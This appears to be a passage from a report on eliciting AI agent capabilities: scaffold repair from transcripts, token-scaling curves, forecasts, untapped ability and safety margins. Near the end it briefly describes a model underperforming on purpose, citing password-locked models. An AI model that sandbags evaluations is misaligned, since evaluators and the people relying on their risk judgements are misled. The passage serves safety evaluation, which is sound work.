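Kirgis and colleagues tried to use the failures in two pilot runs to improve an agent's scaffold, with little success. They gave the logs to Claude Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model, and asked it to change the scaffold to prevent the same failures. It made broad changes based on single examples and replaced rules throughout the scaffold, but none of the changes seemed to address the main problems. The researchers had also noticed that the agents settled on an approach too early, so they barred the agent from writing its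 paper for the first 48 hours unless a second copy of the model judged that it had explored enough. In the next run, one agent still stopped exploring after five hours.

The diagnosis was right, since the same failure came back, but knowing about the failure wasn't enough to prevent it. The result is weak evidence about repairs in general, because Fable 5 had only two pilot runs to work from and the failures may have come from limits of the model that no scaffold could fix.

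In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), Lin, Liu and colleagues had more data and a clearer measure of success. They started with a scaffold that gave GPT-5.4 only a shell and ran it on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2. Another copy of GPT-5.4 read the transcripts and wrote a report for each task on what had gone wrong. A third copy used the reports to edit the scaffold. After ten rounds, GPT-5.4 solved 77.0% of the tasks with the best scaffold, up from 69.7% at the start.

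The system had used those tasks to make its edits. On SWE-bench Verified, which it had not used, the score rose only from 75.2% to 75.6%. That is two more tasks out of 500, which could easily be luck, although the new scaffold also used 12% fewer tokens. The scaffold raised the scores of three models from other companies by 5 to 10 points, but on the same 89 tasks. Lin and colleagues conclude that the edits contain general engineering experience, but the results could be explained at least as well by many of the edits being suited to those 89 tasks.

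*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), a survey, describes better evidence for successful repairs. It comes from Meta-Harness, a system that rewrites a scaffold's code after searching through transcripts, scores and earlier changes. Its developers tested the results on held-out tasks and with other models, and the core structure of the scaffold carried over. The system also made better repairs when it had full transcripts than when it had only scores, so transcripts contain useful information about better agents that is missing from the scores.

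Such repairs may still depend closely on the original agent. *Self-Harness* (2026) describes edits that raised MiniMax M2.5's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 42.2% to 53.9%. These edits made the agent create required files earlier, handle structured tool content more carefully, and change course after a long series of tool calls. The edits the system kept were specific to the model and the type of task.

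### Predicting new errors is harder than predicting repairs

A successful repair shows that someone found an error that the old agent made and the new agent avoids. The strong reading also requires predicting errors that the new agent will make but the old one did not.

Lin and colleagues tested both kinds of prediction. Whenever the model edited the scaffold, it had to predict which tasks the edit would fix and which it might break. They checked these predictions against the next round of runs. Precision is the share of predictions that came true, and recall is the share of actual changes that the model had predicted.

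| | Precision | Precision of random guesses | Recall | Recall of random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that the edits would fix | 33.7% | 6.5% | 51.4% | 10.6% |
| Tasks that would newly fail | 11.8% | 5.6% | 11.1% | 5.4% |

The model predicted about half of the improvements but missed almost nine out of ten new failures. Lin and colleagues conclude that the model could explain why an edit should help but couldn't reliably name the tasks the edit would break.

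Comparing the model with random guessing overstates even its skill at predicting improvements, because the random guesses cover all 89 tasks and only a failing task can improve. The averages imply that roughly 25 tasks were failing in a typical round and about six of them improved. Random guesses among the failing tasks would therefore be right about a quarter of the time, compared with a third for the model's predictions. For new failures, the averages imply that the model made about five correct predictions across all nine rounds. Random guesses among the passing tasks would have produced three or four, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

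On the other hand, some of the changes were probably luck. A task that the agent solves half the time will often seem to improve or get worse between rounds even if the scaffold stays the same, and no reader could predict this. These figures may therefore understate how well the model foresees the real effects of its edits.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, used a similar test for smaller changes. They asked agents to predict how editing a model's prompt would change its behaviour, then compared the predictions with experiments. Agents that could also use tools for reading the model's internal activity did no better than agents that only read the transcript. If this also holds for scaffold changes, such tools won't make up for what the transcripts leave out.

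### How to test the claim directly

An evaluator could test whether agent A's transcripts show the errors that a similar agent B would make. Someone reads agent A's transcripts and a description of agent B's scaffold, then writes down which errors agent B will make on which tasks. The evaluator locks this list before agent B's first run. Both agents should use the same model version, tasks and budget.

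The predictions have to be specific enough to turn out false. "The agent will report the value for the wrong group" meets this standard, but "the agent will show poor judgement" is true of almost any failed run. After agent B has attempted each task several times, readers who haven't seen the predictions should record its errors, because a reader who has seen them may interpret an ambiguous failure as a predicted one.

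We need two baselines for the score. The first is how well the transcripts predict agent A's own errors in a new set of runs. If they don't predict all of them, we can't attribute every missed error of agent B to the change of scaffold. The second is a list of errors predicted by someone who has read the description of agent B's scaffold but none of the transcripts, because an experienced engineer can predict some errors from the design alone.

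Suppose agent B makes 20 different errors. The list made from agent A's transcripts contains 15 predictions, of which 9 come true, so its precision is 60% and its recall is 45%. A list made the same way for agent A's new runs has a recall of 70%, and the engineer who read no transcripts reaches 35%. Luck and rare errors therefore account for about 30 points of the missing recall, and the new scaffold accounts for another 25. Reading the transcripts added 10 points to the engineer's recall. The weak reading would be true here, but the strong reading would be false because the list missed more than half of agent B's errors.

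## How far can the estimates be stretched to agents that nobody has built yet?

A developer has to decide whether to release a model before most of the agents that will use it exist. Evaluators have no runs of those agents to read or edit, so they can only extend patterns from existing agents. Researchers have extended curves of score against compute, expressed past improvements as equivalent amounts of extra training, and projected trends across successive models.

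### Extending a curve of score against tokens

An agent sometimes fails only because it runs out of tokens. An evaluator can estimate how it would do with more by plotting its score against the tokens used. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues measured such curves at AISI in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI between 5 and 30 million tokens per run on five benchmarks, and added AISI's existing results on two sets of security tasks.

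The main runs used a ReAct loop that replaced older history with a summary once the history passed 130,000 tokens. The agent could submit up to 999 answers. In half the runs it learned whether each answer was correct, and in the other half it learned only that its answer had been saved. A judge model ended a run if three answers in a row were equivalent.

Let $\kappa_i$ be the number of tokens at which run $i$ first produces a correct answer, with $\kappa_i$ infinite if it never does. The curve for $N$ runs is

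$$S(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t),$$

which is the share of runs that have succeeded by $t$ tokens. To extend the curve past the largest tested budget $T$, an evaluator needs its slope there. McFadyen and colleagues measure the slope over the last doubling,

$$g = \frac{S(T) - S(T/2)}{\log_{10} 2},$$

in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If the last doubling added 1.5 points, $g$ is about 5, and a straight line on a logarithmic scale predicts another 5 points at ten times the budget. McFadyen and colleagues use $g$ only to describe where curves flatten. Using it to predict assumes that the curve stays straight, which it can't do all the way to 100%.

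The slope also depends on very few runs. McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as nearly flat when $g$ is below 1, meaning the last doubling added less than 0.3 points. With 430 runs per model in each feedback condition on Terminal-Bench, two late successes are enough for a curve to count as rising. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, supplied only 12 tasks and so 60 runs, and a single late success there gives a slope of 5.5. Because $S(t)$ can never fall, chance can't produce negative slopes to offset the positive ones.

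The gains over larger ranges are easier to trust. The table compares them with the gains from two other ways of using tokens. All gains are in percentage points, averaged over the six models.

| Benchmark | Raising the usual token limit to the largest tested | Allowing more than one answer per run | Splitting the largest budget among ten separate runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 11.7 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
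| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.9 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | 1.3 | 10.4 | 6.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.3 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 0.3 | 14.2 | 28.3 |

On HealthBench, splitting the same total number of tokens among ten runs raised the share of questions on which at least one run did well from 50% to 78%. The flat curve was therefore clearly not a ceiling, though an evaluator who looked only at the first column would conclude that agents had almost nothing left to gain. Someone using the agent would still have to recognise the best of the ten answers.

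The stopping rule explains part of the flatness. On SWE-bench Pro, 92% of the runs without feedback ended because the agent repeated itself, so a higher token limit couldn't have helped them. Only 8% ended because the agent ran out of tokens. A scaffold that made the agent start again with a different approach might have used the extra tokens better, and McFadyen and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound on what more elaborate methods could achieve.

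McFadyen and colleagues' scoring pushes the curves in the other direction. They counted a run as a success if any of its answers was correct, even when the agent had no way of knowing which one. When they scored only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The published curves therefore describe an agent with a good way of choosing among its own answers. An agent can use a test suite to choose when it writes code, but choosing is much harder when it gives medical advice.

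On the security tasks, the tested budgets were too small to find a limit. All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens on a set of 71 puzzles. On a simulated network attack with 32 steps, two of the five models levelled off before 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed unable to get any further, and Claude Mythos Preview probably levelled off because it had already completed most of the steps. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the company Irregular, had already argued that evaluators need large token budgets to measure recent models' security skills.

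A curve measured on one model also predicts the next model's curve poorly. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models' scores levelled off early, while most later models kept improving at larger budgets. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models mainly solved more tasks and solved them more reliably, while their token savings were less consistent. A fixed token limit will therefore tend to hide more of what a newer model can do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* adds that raising the limit changes how fast AI seems to be improving.

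A natural place to end the curve is the largest sum that someone would pay. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* gives two reasons why agents are using more compute. They may be doing larger tasks, for which a person would also cost more, or they may be using more compute relative to what a person would cost for the same task. Only the second brings an agent closer to the point where hiring a person is cheaper. METR (2024) recommends a compute budget of at least twice the cost of human labour for the task in its example protocol for testing autonomous abilities. Well-funded attackers may be willing to spend far more than that on a task they care about.

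### Extending a score to more attempts

An average score isn't enough to predict how much more attempts would help. Suppose an agent succeeds in 20% of its runs. If it has a 20% chance on every task, it will solve about 89% of the tasks at least once when given ten attempts at each. If it always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the others, ten attempts will still solve only 20%. The average is the same in both cases, and an evaluator can't distinguish them by running each task once.

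Repeated runs improve the estimate, but a few runs still leave it very uncertain. An agent that fails a task five times in a row may still have a success rate of up to 45% on it, at 95% confidence. McFadyen and colleagues ran five attempts per task in each feedback condition, so an agent may still solve some tasks that look impossible in one condition if the user keeps retrying.

With a fixed total token budget, several short attempts can also do worse than one long attempt. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten short runs overtook one long run once the total budget reached about 219,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, they needed 9 to 10 million tokens to do so, since each run needs enough tokens to make progress. Even at the full budget, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did better on FrontierMath with one long run. The gain from splitting the budget shrank with newer models on all five benchmarks,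 so a forecast based on older models would probably overstate that gain.

### Restating an improvement as extra training

Scores on different benchmarks are hard to compare, because ten points on an easy benchmark may mean less than two points on a hard one. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed measuring the benefit of an enhancement in a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have to increase a model's training compute to improve its score as much as the enhancement does.

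The compute-equivalent gain of an enhancement is the factor by which a plain model's training compute would have to increase to match the score the model gets with the enhancement. Davidson and colleagues reviewed published work on tool use, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several solutions, and generating training data. Most of the enhancements had a gain of more than 5, and some more than 20. Some also needed fine-tuning, which typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

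Converting an enhancement's gain into an equivalent increase in training compute is very sensitive to how quickly scores rise with compute. Suppose an enhancement adds 7 points to a score. If ten times the training compute adds 10 points, the enhancement is equivalent to multiplying compute by $10^{7/10}$, or about 5. If ten times the compute adds only 5 points, the same enhancement is equivalent to multiplying it by $10^{7/5}$, or about 25. Halving the slope therefore squares the estimated multiplier. Evaluators rarely know the slope precisely, because measuring it requires several comparable models trained with different amounts of compute.

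People have since used the unit to describe the speed of AI progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that more computing and better algorithms in the first stage of training are together equivalent to increasing training compute more than tenfold each year. Improvements made after that stage add a factor of about three per year, bringing the total to more than thirtyfold. That factor describes the best systems of each year, and part of it comes from further training that companies apply to new models, so it doesn't forecast how much a released model will gain from better scaffolds each year. Someone who can use last year's model only through a company's interface can add a better scaffold, but can't repeat the company's training.

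A gain measured on one kind of task doesn't carry over to others. Davidson and colleagues note that different enhancements help on different tasks. A web browser may help as much as a great deal of extra training on questions about recent events, but not help at all on a geometry problem. The average gain over many tasks can therefore be a badly wrong estimate for the one dangerous ability a risk assessor cares about.

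### Forecasting lightly and heavily elicited agents

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, projected scores into the future directly, with one forecast for agents in a simple scaffold and another for the best agents anyone would publish. Their method has two steps. A straight line first predicts a leading model's rating $z$ on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two models, from its release date $x$. An S-shaped curve then predicts the benchmark score $y$ from the rating:

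$$z = cx + d, \qquad y = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(ez+f)}}.$$

In the exponent $ez + f$, $e$ is a fitted parameter, like $c$, $d$ and $f$. The rating is useful because companies rarely publish how much compute they used to train a model, but nearly every leading model has a rating. Pimpale and colleagues tested the method by fitting it to older models and predicting how newer ones would score on six benchmarks of questions and instructions. The predictions were typically off by about 9.5 percentage points. Some of these tests covered forecasts only two months ahead, so they gave little evidence about forecasts for the following year.

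For the light forecast, Pimpale and colleagues ran 17 models in one scaffold with a shell, Python and a file editor, and limited each run to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. For the heavy forecast, they added the best scores from public leaderboards. These were their predictions for January 2026:

| Benchmark | Lightly elicited | Heavily elicited |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
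| Cybench | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where 1 is the expert baseline) | 0.73 | No forecast |

The gap between the two forecasts is 33 points on SWE-bench Verified and 11 on Cybench. Pimpale and colleagues point out that people had probably put far less work into Cybench scaffolds. The heavy forecast can include only improvements that somebody has already made and published, so a neglected benchmark will have a small gap even if more work would produce a large one. The smaller gap on Cybench therefore doesn't show that models had less untapped ability in security.

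### How the forecasts turned out

Results from 2026 allow a partial check of the light forecast on SWE-bench Verified, and it was too low. The forecast was 54% for January 2026 and 90% for January 2028, which implies about 58% for March 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.4. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, GPT-5.4 solved 75.2% of the tasks in a scaffold with only a shell, a score that the forecast curve reaches around December 2026.

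The comparison is slightly unfair. Pimpale and colleagues intended their forecast for agents that don't use extra computing during a run, whereas GPT-5.4 can reason at length before it acts. They had warned that models trained to reason this way might improve faster than the trend. Lin and colleagues may also have allowed longer runs. Even so, the forecast of what a simple scaffold would achieve in early 2026 was wrong by about 17 points.

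The heavy forecast did better. It predicted a score of 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. In Wu and colleagues' 2026 experiments on wrong suggestions, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.0% before they added any suggestions. The date of that result falls inside the interval, but an interval almost two years wide is not a demanding test.

Together, the two results suggest that the gap between light and heavy elicitation on this benchmark shrank. The forecast had expected a gap of 33 points. One likely reason is that companies now train models to do what scaffolds used to prompt them to do, such as isolating a bug, writing a test and trying again. The gap measured on one generation of models may therefore greatly overstate the gap for the next, at least on tasks that companies train for.

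There had been a wide gap before. Pimpale and colleagues got about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in their own scaffold, while another team had reached 62.2% with a model of the same name. Anthropic released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, so a difference between versions may explain part of the gap. But an evaluator who had published 33% as the model's ability would have been too low by almost a factor of two.

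When a new team beats an old score, the test may have changed as well as the agent. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) describes Palisade Research's tests on InterCode's 100 security puzzles. Palisade fixed minor technical faults in the benchmark's software and excluded some puzzles that no agent could solve. Google DeepMind had also excluded some. These corrections are sensible, but they raise the score of any agent. If an agent solves 60 of 100 puzzles and the evaluator then removes 15 impossible ones, its score rises from 60% to about 71% without any improvement in the agent. Measuring how much the earlier team had underestimated the model would require running both agents on the same corrected list, with the same version of the model.

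### How much ability is still untapped?

Some researchers believe that current models could do far more than anyone has yet got them to do, and call the difference an overhang. They argue that companies move on to the next model before exploring the last one, and that people keep finding new uses for old models. They also think people tend to treat abilities they haven't seen as if they didn't exist. For a score to hold for years, the evaluator would have to be better at elicitation than everyone who will work with the model in that time.

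Others expect only small further gains from a fixed model at a reasonable cost. Companies now train models by rewarding them for completing tasks, and this training should already bring out the abilities that are easy to reach. On this view, many failures come from limits in the model's reasoning that no scaffold can fix. Extra computing still helps, but it is usually expensive.

The evidence on programming favours the second group. METR found no significant gain from Claude Code or Codex over its own scaffolds, and McFadyen and colleagues gained very little by raising already large token limits. Lin and colleagues improved a scaffold over ten rounds, but it barely raised the score on new software bugs. Developers have spent years training models and building scaffolds for these tasks, so programming should have the least room for further gains from scaffolding.

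Tasks without a clear end leave more room for improvement. In one, an agent must write instructions for generating poems that please a judge whose taste it doesn't know, and it can have only a limited number of poems scored. Claude Opus 4.6 roughly doubled its final score when it was told in the prompt that a near-perfect score was possible and given suggestions on how to search for one, and the scaffold handed its work to a fresh copy whenever it tried to finish. Ordering the agent to keep working was less useful, because it usually claimed to have run out of ideas, with more than half of its allowance left on average.

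An agent that stops early hasn't shown what it could do with the rest of its budget, but spending the rest wouldn't necessarily have helped. GPT-5.6 Sol spent all its money on the research project that Kirgis and colleagues gave it and still failed. The ARC-AGI-3 results are stronger evidence that a model can have ability its usual setup doesn't bring out, because changing two settings tripled the same model's score on the same games.

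*The Capability Frontier* finds that benchmarks miss 82% of model performance, but this is little evidence of a very large overhang in any one model. The figure is the reduction in error rate from combining 21 models and repeated runs, relative to the best single model on each benchmark at the same cost. It is corrected for the luck involved in taking the highest of several noisy scores. A system that always chose the right model and run could achieve this reduction without any of the 21 models improving.

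Those who expect a small overhang have proposed putting an upper limit on it for messy tasks by assuming that a model could do as well on them as it does on the tasks its developer trained it for. If a model completes 80% of programming jobs that take a person four hours, but only 40% of four-hour jobs in running a business, the evaluator would plan for 80% on both. This assumption is cautious if the business jobs are harder for reasons unrelated to elicitation, but not cautious enough if the model could also do much better at programming, or if business jobs need an ability in which the model is already stronger.

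A more direct test would be to run a model from a year or two ago in the best current scaffolds, with a token limit that its original evaluators would have thought generous. If it scored close to the newest models, the older model could have achieved much of the recent progress when it was first evaluated. A gain of only a few points would suggest that the original evaluation was nearly right.

### What breaks an extrapolation

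The combined gain from several improvements is often smaller than the sum of their separate gains. Suppose a planning step lets an agent complete 10 tasks it had failed, and a larger budget also lets it complete 10. If 6 tasks are in both groups, the two changes together add only 14. The problem is worse for compute-equivalent gains, because people combine them by multiplying. Two enhancements worth a factor of 5 each are worth a factor of 25 together only if their benefits don't overlap.

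The estimate can also be too low. Some of the models that McFadyen and colleagues tested can read only 200,000 tokens at once. Letting such a model use 10 million tokens in total would help little without summaries of its history, and summaries would help little if the agent stopped after 50,000 tokens. An evaluator who tested each change separately would find that neither helps much, and would miss their combined benefit.

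Tuning scaffolds to the test tasks makes a trend look steeper than it is. Pimpale and colleagues note that the best scaffolds for a benchmark often contain prior knowledge about it, such as separate prompts for finding a bug, writing test cases and retrying. A forecast based on these scores predicts how well agents will do after their developers have studied the benchmark. Developers facing a new kind of task start without that knowledge. The models may also have seen some of the test tasks in training, which McFadyen and colleagues consider possible for FrontierMath.

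The extrapolation assumes that the model stays the same, but further training changes it, sometimes by a lot. In METR's 2024 measurements, OpenAI's training of GPT-4 raised the score far more than METR's scaffolds did. Davidson and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning is cheap, so if a model's weights are public, a curve measured before such training may be out of date within weeks.

A model could also underperform on purpose. Its curve would then be flat across all budgets, and any forecast based on its scores would be too low. The password-locked models in *The Elicitation Game* show that training can produce this behaviour. Extrapolating the low scores would not reveal the hidden ability, so the evaluator has to try to bring it out with different prompts or further training.

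### Safety margins

Since no method predicts future agents reliably, an evaluator can allow for the error by adding a safety margin, treating the model as more capable than it appeared in the test. METR's example protocol has a scale for doing this. The protocol sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person, with each level covering tasks four times as long as the one before. The evaluator averages the agent's success rate within each level and adds up the averages to get $L$. The agent's horizon in hours is

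$$H = \frac{4^L}{60}.$$

In one of METR's examples, an agent completes 100% of tasks that take a few minutes, 94%, 80% and 50% of tasks at the next three levels, and 10% of day-long tasks. This gives $L = 3.34$ and a horizon of about 1.7 hours. If a better scaffold added 10 percentage points at each of five levels, $L$ would rise by 0.5 and the horizon would double, because $4^{0.5} = 2$. An agent measured at 40 minutes would then have to be treated as having an 80-minute horizon.

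In its protocol, METR asks the evaluator to adjust the agent's score for later training and some number of months of elicitation, then compare the adjusted score with a threshold. The number of months depends on the decision being made. Before releasing weights, for example, a developer has to consider all the fine-tuning that others might do. The protocol offers no standard margin, and METR describes predictions based on its own measurements of elicitation as "very approximate estimates".

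METR thought that if a model's measured horizon is below one hour, then using or releasing it, or building a successor with up to four times the effective compute, is unlikely to create more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm. METR called this very conservative. It has since estimated horizons of several hours for leading models, using a different calculation, so the one-hour bound no longer helps with those models.

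The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Following it is optional, since developers may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the code separately requires developers to use state-of-the-art elicitation methods that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. The methods must match both the abilities of people who might misuse the model and its expected use. Examples include changing the computing power, scaffold, tools and prompts, and fine-tuning the model. A developer that tests only its own product's scaffold would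 therefore fall short if likely attackers could build a better one.

Developers who sign the code must also add an "appropriate" safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for improvements in the model's abilities after the assessment, under-elicitation in the tests, and safeguards that people may get around. The code doesn't set a number for the margin. Instead, the developer must tell the EU's AI Office how it elicited the model, what margin it used and under what foreseeable conditions its reasons for going ahead would no longer hold. The report also describes how the developer plans to develop the model over the next six months, and includes at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant evaluation.

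METR (2025) has also drafted a sample safety framework for developers, based partly on the code. Its summary calls for state-of-the-art elicitation and "appropriate safety margins", again without a figure. A company that adopted this wording would still have to decide how much better other people's agents might be than its own.

The code requires the margin to take into account the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", which suggests how a company could choose its size. A developer could publish a forecast for each model at release, such as the best score that any outside team will reach within a year, and record how far the forecast fell short. The light forecast for SWE-bench Verified fell short by about 17 points. One miss isn't enough to set a margin, but with twenty, the developer could choose a margin large enough to have covered nineteen of them.
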